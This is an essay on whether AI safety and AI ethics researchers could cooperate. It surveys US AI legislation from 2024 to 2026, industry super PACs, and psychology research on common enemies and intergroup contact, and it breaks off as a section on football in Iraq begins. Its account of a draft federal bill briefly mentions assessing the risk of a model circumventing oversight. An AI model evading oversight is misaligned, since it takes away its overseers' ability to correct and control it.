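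Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to guard against disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage if their models cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic justice. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all worried about losing control of AI, supported it. Ethics researchers do not seem to have been prominent in the campaign.

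California's SB 1047 focused on disasters that many AI ethics researchers considered remote, and it did little about biased decisions or exploited workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out models by size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings or for critical decisions. Ethics researchers could easily have made the same objection. California passed a narrower law on the most powerful models a year later.

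The best candidate for a shared goal was defeating a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation concerned with the social harms of AI and the power of technology companies, testified against the moratorium in the House. The Future of Life Institute also opposed it, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an AI company founded by people worried about safety. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

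People from both communities therefore wanted the same thing and got it, but it's less clear that they needed each other. State attorneys general, governors and child safety campaigners also fought the moratorium, which might have failed even if neither research community had opposed it. The lopsided vote is weak evidence for this, because some senators who had backed the moratorium voted to remove it after a last-minute compromise collapsed. The two communities also seem to have worked mainly in parallel, through their own organisations and contacts.

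The moratorium's supporters then tried other routes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI laws that the administration considers onerous also became ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act.

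The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group whose work on AI overlaps with that of ethics researchers, opposed all three moves. It argued that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. A campaign like this has little need for a broad alliance, which may sway a senator but doesn't change the legal question a judge has to decide.

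The Colorado case also shows that a threat to "state AI laws" doesn't affect both communities equally. Colorado's 2024 act was mainly about discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the act, the state replaced it with a version that relied on notices. EPIC said this removed many important safety and testing requirements. The change was a loss for people worried about biased decisions, but it didn't affect state laws on catastrophic risk.

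### Blocking a measure and agreeing on a new one

Two groups can block a proposal for different reasons, as long as both prefer the present situation to it. An ethics researcher might have opposed the 2025 moratorium to protect laws on biased hiring software, while a safety researcher might have opposed it to leave room for laws on runaway AI. Neither had to think the other's laws were good.

The two communities can only support a new law together if they both prefer its text to the present situation, and there may be no such text. They also have to agree on what to drop when legislators won't accept everything. So it is unsurprising that the fight over the moratorium, which had the clearest support from both communities, was an attempt to stop something. Their agreement there doesn't show that they could write a law together.

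The coalition letter of September 2026 sought new regulation. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

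The list of signatories at first looks like an alliance between the safety and ethics sides. The safety organisations were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and several advocacy groups. Beside them were Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Common Sense Media, which campaign on consumer rights, democracy and children's use of media. The individuals included Malo Bourgon of Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

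But DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute did not sign, and none of the five individuals is known for work on AI ethics. Consumer advocates share many concerns with ethics researchers, but they are different people. Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute have no long public feud, so they had little to reconcile, and their joint signature should not be counted as peace between the safety and ethics research communities.

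Nobody has said publicly whether the organisers invited ethics researchers, but the letter would have put many of them off anyway. Its signatories declared that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, a claim Gebru and her co-authors could hardly have endorsed. They said further child safety rules for chatbots deserved attention but left them out of their minimum demands, and they did not mention bias or the people who label training data. Ethics researchers would probably have liked the demand to preserve state laws, so a shorter letter making only that demand might have attracted more of them.

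### Trading state powers for a federal safety standard

The hardest case arises when Congress offers safety researchers what they want in exchange for something ethics researchers want to keep. Suppose a federal standard against catastrophic risk is worth 10 points to safety researchers and 1 to ethics researchers, while the states' power to regulate AI is worth 3 to safety researchers and 10 to ethics researchers.

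| Outcome | Safety researchers | Ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No federal standard, states keep their powers | 3 | 10 |
| Federal standard, states lose their powers | 10 | 1 |
| Federal standard, states keep their powers | 13 | 11 |

Both communities like the last outcome best, so they have a shared goal as long as it is achievable. But suppose it has a 10% chance of passing, while the trade in the middle row has a 50% chance. Compared with having no federal standard, safety researchers gain 1 point on average from a campaign for the best outcome (10% of 10) and 3.5 from a campaign for the trade (50% of 7). Ethics researchers lose 4.5 points on average from a campaign for the trade (50% of 9). Two communities that agree on the ideal law can thus become opponents as soon as legislators offer a different one, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

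Congress came fairly close to offering this trade in June 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they handle serious incidents and how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Developers that broke the safety rules could have been liable for up to $1 million a day.

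In exchange, the draft would have preempted (overridden) for three years state laws specifically about developing AI models, but not laws about using them. A document from Trahan's office listed two Californian examples: a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking. Ethics researchers had reason to care about both, since the reply to the pause letter had raised stolen data and watermarks.

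Safety groups rejected the offer. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group was already advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it partly because states had done more for child safety and consumer protection. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

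An ethics researcher who expects the safety side to trade away her priorities should find this somewhat reassuring, but it isn't conclusive. The draft would also have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois, so safety groups were partly defending their own victories. Steinhauser said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, which leaves open what he would accept in exchange for a stronger one. And advocates like these may be more willing to defend their coalition partners than a researcher who thinks extinction is a few years away.

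The sponsors revised their proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected children and regulated organisations that use AI. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

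Under the narrower version, safety researchers would have given up some of their own state protections for a federal one, because the three areas are the subject of state safety laws. Most of the laws that ethics researchers value would have survived. That is much fairer, but it also gives ethics researchers little reason to campaign for or against the bill. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending. Eleven other AI measures cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

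The safety side doesn't negotiate as a single group, either. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that AI safety advocates had widely criticised it. If Congress passed such a bill, ethics researchers might well blame the safety community for a deal that many of its members had opposed.

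On 19 November, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, which would let state laws stand if they protected people more than the federal law. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had compared it in *The strongest AI bills yet* with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so on paper they all resemble the best outcome in the table.

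The bills differ in how they would regulate the most advanced models. MONITOR would require government approval before a company releases one, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This liability provision is the most likely to interest ethics researchers, since accountability is one of their main concerns, but it's unclear which researchers from either community support any of these bills.

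The trade could easily come back. None of the bills is law, and Hashim and colleagues note that SAFE has one Republican backer and the others have none. Democrats will control the House from January, but the president, who ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws, would normally have to sign any bill Congress passes. If he or Republican senators demand preemption in exchange for a federal standard, both communities will have to decide how much they value the alliance.

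### Whether joint campaigns changed anyone's mind

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these campaigns made AI safety and AI ethics researchers like each other more, or led them to write papers together. The record shows joint action, or something close to it, mostly by advocacy organisations.

A survey of researchers who campaigned together would not show whether campaigning improved relations, because people who agree to sign a letter with the other community probably disliked it less to begin with. A better study would survey the same people before and after a campaign, include similar researchers who were not asked to take part, and compare campaigns that won with campaigns that lost. Given Worchel's results, we would expect a lost campaign to leave former rivals on worse terms than no campaign at all.

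Existing co-authorship data can't fill the gap. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied run from 2020 to 2025, and the Senate voted on the moratorium in mid-2025. If an ethics researcher and a safety researcher met while fighting the moratorium and decided to work together, most of what they wrote together would have appeared too late to be counted.

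## Shared opponents

Two groups that cannot agree on a law may still have a common enemy, a third party that both oppose whether or not they want the same outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union both fought Nazi Germany, and winning the war was a superordinate goal because each badly needed the other's help. They did not share a goal for postwar Germany, where the United States wanted a capitalist democracy and the Soviet Union wanted a communist state. By the end of 1949 there were two German states and the former allies were enemies. By contrast, the boys who pulled the truck at Robbers Cave all wanted the same lunch, so success gave them nothing new to fight over.

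### The 1949 camp

Sherif used a common enemy at his first camp, in 1949. Boys from the two hostile groups formed a softball team and played a team from a neighbouring town. Sherif reported that this was effective, but he had tried it as a convenient way to calm the boys after the experiment, so the evidence is weaker than for the shared tasks of 1954. The boys also had to cooperate to play the match, so it is hard to tell whether having a common opponent or simply being on the same team made the difference.

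He decided against repeating it in 1954 because uniting some groups against others means "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". That is an argument rather than a finding, and it assumes the aim is to have less conflict overall. A researcher who thinks AI companies are doing serious harm may be happy to replace a feud between academics with a larger fight against the companies.

### Why an enemy might unite people

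*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews economists' attempts to explain why people cooperate more when they face a common enemy, which can be a person, a group or a force of nature. One explanation is that a threat makes each side's effort more critical. Suppose each AI research community loses 100 points if a bill passes and 20 points if it campaigns against the bill. If the bill's backers are weak enough for either community to beat alone, each would rather let the other campaign. If the backers are strong enough that only a joint campaign can win, a community that stays out saves 20 points but loses 100. If even a joint campaign would fail, both communities do better by not campaigning.

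On this account, cooperation depends on how strong the enemy is. De Jaegher also describes a group of models that treat the alliance as a coalition in a contest. Neither approach requires the two communities to like each other.

Other explanations do involve liking. According to Fritz Heider's balance theory (1958), people prefer their likes and dislikes to fit together, so they warm to anyone who opposes someone they dislike. They might also do so because the other person shares their opinions, is taking their side, or could be useful in a fight. In *My Enemy's Enemy Is My Friend*, Aronson and Cope (1968) tested whether the effect would still occur without any of these reasons.

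Eighty students at the University of Texas each wrote three short stories. An experimenter told all of them that their stories were uncreative. He was gentle with half of them and seemed to enjoy criticizing the others. Each student then overheard a supervisor either praise or harshly criticize a report the experimenter had written. The supervisor did not know how the experimenter had treated the student. Afterwards, a secretary asked the student to help the supervisor by making some phone calls. The table shows the average number of calls students offered to make.

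| | Supervisor harsh to experimenter | Supervisor pleasant to experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter had been harsh to student | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Experimenter had been gentle to student | 6.3 | 13.5 |

Students offered about twice as much help to their enemy's enemy as to their enemy's friend. But the supervisor they were helping was a stranger, so they had no earlier grievance against him. An ethics researcher who hears a safety researcher attack OpenAI, by contrast, may remember that the same person criticized her field last year.

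The 6.2 in the top row matters as much for the AI dispute as the 12.1. If sharing an enemy makes people like each other more, they should like someone less for being friendly with their enemy.

A third possibility is that the threat makes people see a new, larger "us". *Unite against* (Flade, Klar and Imhoff, 2019) tested this in four studies with 596 people in the United States, Germany and Israel. As Flade explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants saw speakers and their statements, and later had to recall who said what. Someone who often confuses Black speakers with each other, but rarely with white ones, has evidently been sorting the speakers by race. Participants made fewer mistakes of this kind when the speakers discussed a common threat, such as terrorism or disease, than when they discussed daily life. The same happened when the speakers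 were men and women, or Jews and Arabs in Israel.

The speakers did not have to like each other, cooperate or even share a goal, so the effect is easier to produce than Sherif's. It also achieves much less, because people can confuse a safety researcher with an ethics researcher in a memory test without trusting either. However, University of Mainz's *Unite Against* lists three earlier studies, from 1953, 1957 and 2015, in which a common threat reduced prejudice between groups.

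People may also respond more strongly to rivals than to equally dangerous misfortunes. In a Canadian experiment, 120 people in groups of three decided how much money to put into a shared fund that lowered the chance of everyone losing their earnings. They contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money when the instructions described the danger as rival firms rather than an uncertain economy, although the odds were identical. The difference shrank as the danger grew, and disappeared at the highest levels.

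Participants in that experiment could also pay to make the danger look larger or smaller to others in their group. On balance, the highest-ranked participants exaggerated it in all 20 rounds. The leader of an alliance against AI companies would be similarly tempted, and researchers who later discovered the exaggeration might trust their allies less.

### Acting together without liking each other

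American politics is a closer comparison, because Democrats and Republicans already dislike each other and have real disagreements. In the preliminary paper *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, Kaiser and Seier (2023) had 1,403 Americans read a news article about either the threat from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the parties' disagreement over how to respond to the invasion, or how raindrops move on windscreens. Participants then rated how warmly they felt toward each party and played a game for money in which two people had to agree on an action to earn anything.

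Readers of the raindrop article rated their own party 51.4 degrees warmer than the other. Reading about the Russian threat reduced that gap by 2.9 degrees, or about 6%. It also increased the probability of cooperating in the game by about 6.5 percentage points, from 40.3%. The increase was just as large when the partner was from the participant's own party, so the threat seems to have made people more cooperative in general. Reading about the parties' disagreement did not significantly change the threat's effect, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who may dislike the same company for different reasons.

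A similar experiment in September 2023, with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, used warnings about China. The warnings increased support for tougher policies in both parties, whether they came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. They did not reduce Democrats' and Republicans' dislike of each other on any of four measures. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, also found that foreign threats explain little of how polarised Americans are, and that people's responses to a threat mostly reflect the political climate in which they hear about it.

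These experiments suggest that a common enemy is better at getting people to support the same action than at making them like each other. But the participants only read about a threat. Researchers who campaigned together for a year might change more, although it would be hard to separate the effect of having a common enemy from the effect of working together.

### When the enemy weakens or leaves

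An alliance held together by a threat should loosen when the threat recedes. Kaiser and Seier give two examples from American history. Support from both parties for President George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001 faltered with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also suggest that the collapse of the Soviet Union, the parties' common enemy for more than 40 years, contributed to the later growth of partisan hostility. This second claim is harder to establish because partisan media and much else changed over the same period, and Myrick's results count against it.

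An enemy that is still strong can also break up an alliance. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which players form links and an opponent tries to cut them. The opponent can give the players a reason to build a better network, or it can cause the network to fall apart. An AI company could break up an alliance between the two research communities by giving one of them a reason to leave, such as jobs, access to models or a law that community has wanted for years.

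### Leading the Future

The most obvious shared opponent in 2026 was Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs in the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's committees as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

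Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising The Intercept's analysis of election records, reports that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

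People in AI safety clearly regard Leading the Future as an opponent. Brad Carson, whose advocacy group opposed the federal draft in June, helped found Public First to support candidates who favour regulation. The position of ethics researchers is less clear. They have good reason to oppose the network's aims, which would put many of the state laws they value at risk. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the 2025 moratorium on such laws. But ethics researchers have not played a comparable part in the election campaign, and they may oppose a policy without seeing its funders as an enemy they share with the safety community.

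They may also distrust the other side's money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the Public First network. A safety researcher might see the Bores race as a fight between the industry and people who want to regulate it, while an ethics researcher who opposes all the large AI companies might see it as a fight between two groups of companies and investors.

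The threat was also hard to see by the autumn, and researchers are unlikely to unite against spending they do not know about. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the committees changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, and Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

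Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November. Public First called the result "a crushing blow". The losses could test what happens when a shared opponent weakens, though the industry may not stay weak for long, since Leading the Future had reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election and there will be more elections.

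### Advocates of faster development

Accelerationists, who want people to build AI faster, oppose both communities. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later became one of the main funders of Leading the Future. Judging by the memory experiments, sharing an opponent who makes no distinction between them ought to help the two communities see themselves as one group.

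Safety researchers are generally hostile to accelerationists in return, since accelerationists want more of what safety researchers fear. Many ethics researchers oppose accelerationists too, but some put safety researchers in the same category. Gebru and Torres trace both the race to build AGI and the worry about its dangers to one family of movements. Someone who accepts that account would see an argument between an accelerationist and a safety researcher as a dispute within the outgroup, and would have no reason to take sides. Bristow and colleagues treat accelerationists as a separate camp. This seems more useful for predicting what people will do, because accelerationists want companies to build AGI quickly, while many safety researchers want them to slow down or stop.

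### The AI companies

Both communities name the leading AI companies as a problem. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) is largely about how the spread of AI products gives these companies and their owners too much power. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to these companies' work. A person could agree with both sets of demands on OpenAI without accepting both accounts of the danger.

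Some people argue that the two communities already share an opponent, because a few companies with little oversight are responsible for AI's harms. On this view, if current systems are crude and biased, the companies are using the promise of AGI to excuse the damage they do, and if superintelligence is close, they are risking everyone's lives. Either way, the proposed remedy is to limit the companies' power, for example through competition law, liability, copyright suits and controls on computing hardware.

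One strength of this argument is that it does not require anyone to change their mind about extinction. Another is that its supporters openly accept that members of the two communities have serious personal and ethical objections to each other, and want a political coalition anyway. They point out that smaller and poorer coalitions have held back solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They also think ethics researchers would contribute a better analysis of corporate power, while safety researchers would contribute urgency and a reason to regulate research before companies release a product.

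One objection is that members of a broad coalition may stop saying what they think for fear of embarrassing their allies. A more serious problem, and I think the decisive one, is that the remedies can conflict.

The two communities could agree on defeating the largest AI companies and still want opposite things afterwards, as the Allies did in 1945. Many ethics researchers would probably welcome splitting up these companies, because that would disperse their power. But it would also leave more companies racing each other, which some safety researchers think is the most dangerous situation. Those safety researchers would prefer a few developers under strict government control, which ethics researchers might well see as a protected monopoly.

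The other difficulty is that many safety researchers work for AI companies or accept their funding. A safety researcher at OpenAI who tests its models for dangerous abilities may think of herself as a check on the company. An ethics researcher may think the tests make its products look responsible. Both could be right, but the ethics researcher still sees her as an enemy's friend. Aronson and Cope's results suggest that the more strongly a community opposes the companies, the less it will like people who seem close to them.

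Ethics researchers' suspicion extends to people who have never worked for a company. Part of the reason is that, according to the distraction argument, talk of extinction creates hype. Bristow and colleagues report a further worry that such talk can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. On this view, academics who sincerely warn about extinction may be promoting corporate interests without meaning to.

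This helps explain why Gebru and her co-authors attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Balance theory suggests they might have welcomed the institute as their enemy's enemy, since it was asking every AI laboratory to stop its largest training runs. But they apparently thought the letter added to the hype that benefits the companies. The theory's prediction depends on whom people believe to be on the enemy's side.

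Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers would like safety researchers to acknowledge that talking about existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety groups that campaign against the companies could perhaps say this without giving up much. Others would object that it isn't true, and Swoboda and colleagues found little support for several versions of the claim.

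### Company leaders who ask for a slowdown

In late 2026 the leaders of AI companies made it harder to say who the opponent was. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

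A safety researcher whose main fear is a race between companies could reasonably treat Amodei as an ally, but one who wants development to stop would find his proposal far too weak. An ethics researcher might see it as executives writing their own rules and ignoring biased decisions and exploited workers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", which is close to what ethics researchers have long said about warnings of extinction. They therefore share an opponent with Sacks, but few of them would want the light regulation he prefers.

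The leaders' actions will be more informative than their statements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major funder of Leading the Future. On 30 November he and Altman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). If executives support binding laws and stop paying for campaigns against state rules, ethics researchers will have less reason to regard the safety researchers who work with them as complicit. Safety researchers will have more reason to doubt their employers if the campaigns continue.

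### What should happen to joint work

A shared opponent will most likely lead AI safety and AI ethics researchers to act together for about as long as the threat lasts. Joint action should be easiest against a specific target, such as a committee trying to abolish state AI laws, and hardest against "the AI companies", because the two communities disagree about who counts as part of those companies. Hostility between the communities may fall a little, mainly among researchers with no ties to industry.

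Research ties should change much less. A shared opponent gives people a reason to sign a letter together, but writing a paper together takes months and requires a question that both authors want to answer. Corporate power could supply such questions, such as how political spending affects AI laws, but few technical safety researchers are trained to study them. This prediction would be wrong if researchers who campaigned together against Leading the Future began to publish together more often than similar colleagues who did not, and kept doing so after the committee closed.

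## The contact hypothesis and its experimental record

The contact hypothesis is about what happens when members of two groups meet, which AI safety and AI ethics researchers may never do even if they campaign against the same company. Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that "equal status contact" between groups pursuing common goals may reduce prejudice. He thought it would work much better if law, custom or the local atmosphere supported it, and if it led people to see their common interests and common humanity. He had little faith in casual contact, and warned that without deeper engagement, "the more contact the more trouble" (quoted in Paluck, Green and Green, 2019, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*). The seven failed meetings at Robbers Cave fit that warning well.

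### Allport's four conditions

Thomas Pettigrew, Allport's former student, later restated the proposal as four conditions. Suppose a hospital asks a safety researcher and an ethics researcher to assess an AI system for deciding which patients doctors should see first. The table shows how the project could meet or fail each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Project that meets it | Project that fails it |
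|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status | Both groups have the same standing within the situation | Both researchers must approve the conclusions | The safety researcher is in charge and asks the ethics researcher for a short appendix |
| Common goals | Both groups want the same result | Both want the hospital to get a reliable answer | Each wants to show that the other's tests are a waste of money |
| Cooperation | The groups work together to get it | Each needs the other's findings to finish her own part | They write separate halves, and the hospital staples them together |
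| Support from authorities, law or custom | People whose approval matters favour the contact | Their heads of department count the project towards promotion | A head of department warns that the project will look bad |

The groups need equal status only within the contact situation. A famous professor and a doctoral student could meet the condition if each had one vote, though in practice the student might still defer to the professor. Common goals and cooperation are separate conditions, though they are easy to confuse. Two researchers who both want the hospital to get a good answer share a goal even if they never speak. Sherif's superordinate goals combine the two conditions.

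### How meeting people could change attitudes

Allport thought contact would reduce prejudice mainly by teaching people about the other group. An ethics researcher who believes that safety researchers don't care about biased software might meet one who does and correct her opinion of the rest.

Later psychologists proposed that contact also works by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy. People who expect an awkward or hostile conversation tend to avoid it, or to behave stiffly if they can't. One uneventful conversation may make them less nervous about the next. A safety researcher might feel more empathy after hearing what it is like to spend years documenting wrongful arrests and then be told that the real danger lies in the future. Studies have generally supported these two explanations better than the idea that contact works by increasing knowledge.

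Pettigrew proposed some further ways contact could reduce prejudice, summarised in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025). People may adjust their attitudes to match their friendly behaviour, make friends in the other group, and start to question what their own group takes for granted.

Most of these routes can reduce hostility only if it comes from ignorance, anxiety or distance, and some of it may have other causes. An ethics researcher who already knows what a safety researcher believes, and thinks those beliefs do harm, could learn more about her and still dislike her just as much.

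### Why surveys mislead

In 1988 Pettigrew surveyed 3,806 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Those who reported contact with immigrants had much more favorable views of them than those who didn't, even after he adjusted for seven other factors. But tolerant people also seek out contact, so the survey can't show whether the contact or the tolerance came first.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers feel warmly towards the other AI community and 50 are hostile. Forty of the warm researchers and ten of the hostile ones make a friend there, and nobody's attitude changes. Of the 50 researchers with a friend in the other community, 80% are warm, compared with 20% of the 50 without one. In a survey, friendship would appear to greatly reduce hostility, although it had no effect.

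Following people over time helps test the hypothesis, but the results are discouraging. Surveys covering 14 pairs or sets of groups tracked people for up to five years. Few reported a substantial increase in contact, and the researchers found no class of people whose contact increased while their attitudes went from negative to positive.

Researchers who write papers with someone from the other field, like those who campaign together, probably disliked that field less to begin with. Measuring the effect of contact therefore requires assigning people to it at random.

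### From 515 studies to 41

Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's 2006 review did more than any other work to establish the contact hypothesis. They combined 515 studies, with about 250,000 participants from 38 countries, and found that contact was associated with lower prejudice. The average difference was 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). The improvement seemed to extend beyond the people met to their whole group, and even to outgroups not involved in the contact. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that there was little need to demonstrate the general effect again.

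However, 71% of those studies were surveys of the kind just described. Another 24% compared people who had experienced contact with people who had not, without random assignment. Only 5% were experiments.

Paluck and colleagues therefore looked only at experiments that randomly assigned face-to-face contact and measured its effects at least a day after the contact began. The average effect across the 27 they found was 0.39 standard deviations, almost the same as the earlier estimate, and 24 of the results were positive.

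This evidence is weaker than it looks. The larger experiments found smaller effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished. Only three experiments had a detailed analysis plan written in advance, and their average effect was 0.016, or practically zero. Contact worked best on prejudice against people with disabilities, while the average effect for race, ethnicity, religion and immigration was 0.25. Nearly half the experiments used university students, and no experiment on racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25, so there was especially little evidence about people the age of most working researchers.

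The economist Gwen-Jiro Clochard extended the collection to 44 papers in 2024, and the average fell to 0.22. Lowe then searched public registries for experiments whose designers had stated beforehand what they would measure. He counted only the outcomes they had named as most important, so that researchers could not choose whichever result looked best. He found 41 such experiments, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries.

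Twenty-five of the studies isolate the effect of contact, for example by comparing mixed sports teams with teams from a single group. Their average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. The average was 0.13 in studies where contact was part of a larger programme, such as job training, and the comparison group got no programme.

The last column of the table converts these averages into percentage points. If half of the people without contact would give a friendly answer to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an effect of 0.08 standard deviations adds 0.04, or four percentage points.

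| Review | Evidence | Average effect | Friendly answers with contact (50% without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few of them randomised | 0.43 | 71.5% |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised experiments | 0.39 | 69.5% |
| Clochard | 44 papers | 0.22 | 61% |
| Lowe | 25 pre-registered experiments isolating contact | 0.08 | 54% |

Effects vary widely around the average. Lowe estimates that a new programme could plausibly have an effect between −0.2 and 0.35, so between 40% and 67.5% of people would give the friendly answer. About a quarter of programmes can be expected to make relations worse.

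Even 0.08 may slightly overstate the effect, because Lowe could not find results for 12 of the 53 qualifying experiments, and researchers may be slower to write up failures. On the other hand, many of the programmes involved little contact. The median contact lasted one hour, and in half of the programmes each participant met only one member of the other group. But effects were no larger in experiments with longer contact.

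### Whether the four conditions matter

Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact was associated with lower prejudice even where none of Allport's conditions clearly held. They concluded that the conditions help but aren't essential. Paluck and colleagues thought it was too early to say, because none of the 27 experiments they reviewed deliberately varied a condition, and few of the reports described the contact well enough to tell which conditions it met.

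In Lowe's collection, the 14 in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had slightly smaller effects than the rest. Two took place in the Norwegian army, where recruits of the same rank share rooms and tasks for eight weeks under officers who expect them to cooperate, which is probably about as close to Allport's ideal as contact gets. Recruits who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but they did not come to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who lived with women became more egalitarian, but this effect had disappeared six months later.

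Comparing separate experiments is a poor way to judge Allport's four conditions, since the experiments that met all four may have dealt with more stubborn prejudices. Trials that vary one condition at a time are more informative, and their results are more favourable to Allport. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues had supporters of opposing parties spend ten minutes on a joint task. To vary status, they told some pairs that both partners' answers would count towards the reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but the improvement lasted only when the partners had equal status.

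Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers at a factory in West Bengal to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams. Some teams did assembly-line jobs that required constant coordination, and others did jobs that required little. Mixing lowered output on the assembly-line jobs, but those were the only jobs in which it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. This suggests that a joint paper whose authors must argue over every section might improve relations between AI safety and AI ethics researchers more than an edited volume with separate chapters would, though the paper would take longer to write.

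The conditions therefore seem to help without being enough. A programme that meets all of them can still fail.

### Football in northern Iraq

When the Islamic State (ISIS) captured Mosul in June 2014, about 100,000 Christians fled to Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested whether playing on the same football team could improve relations.

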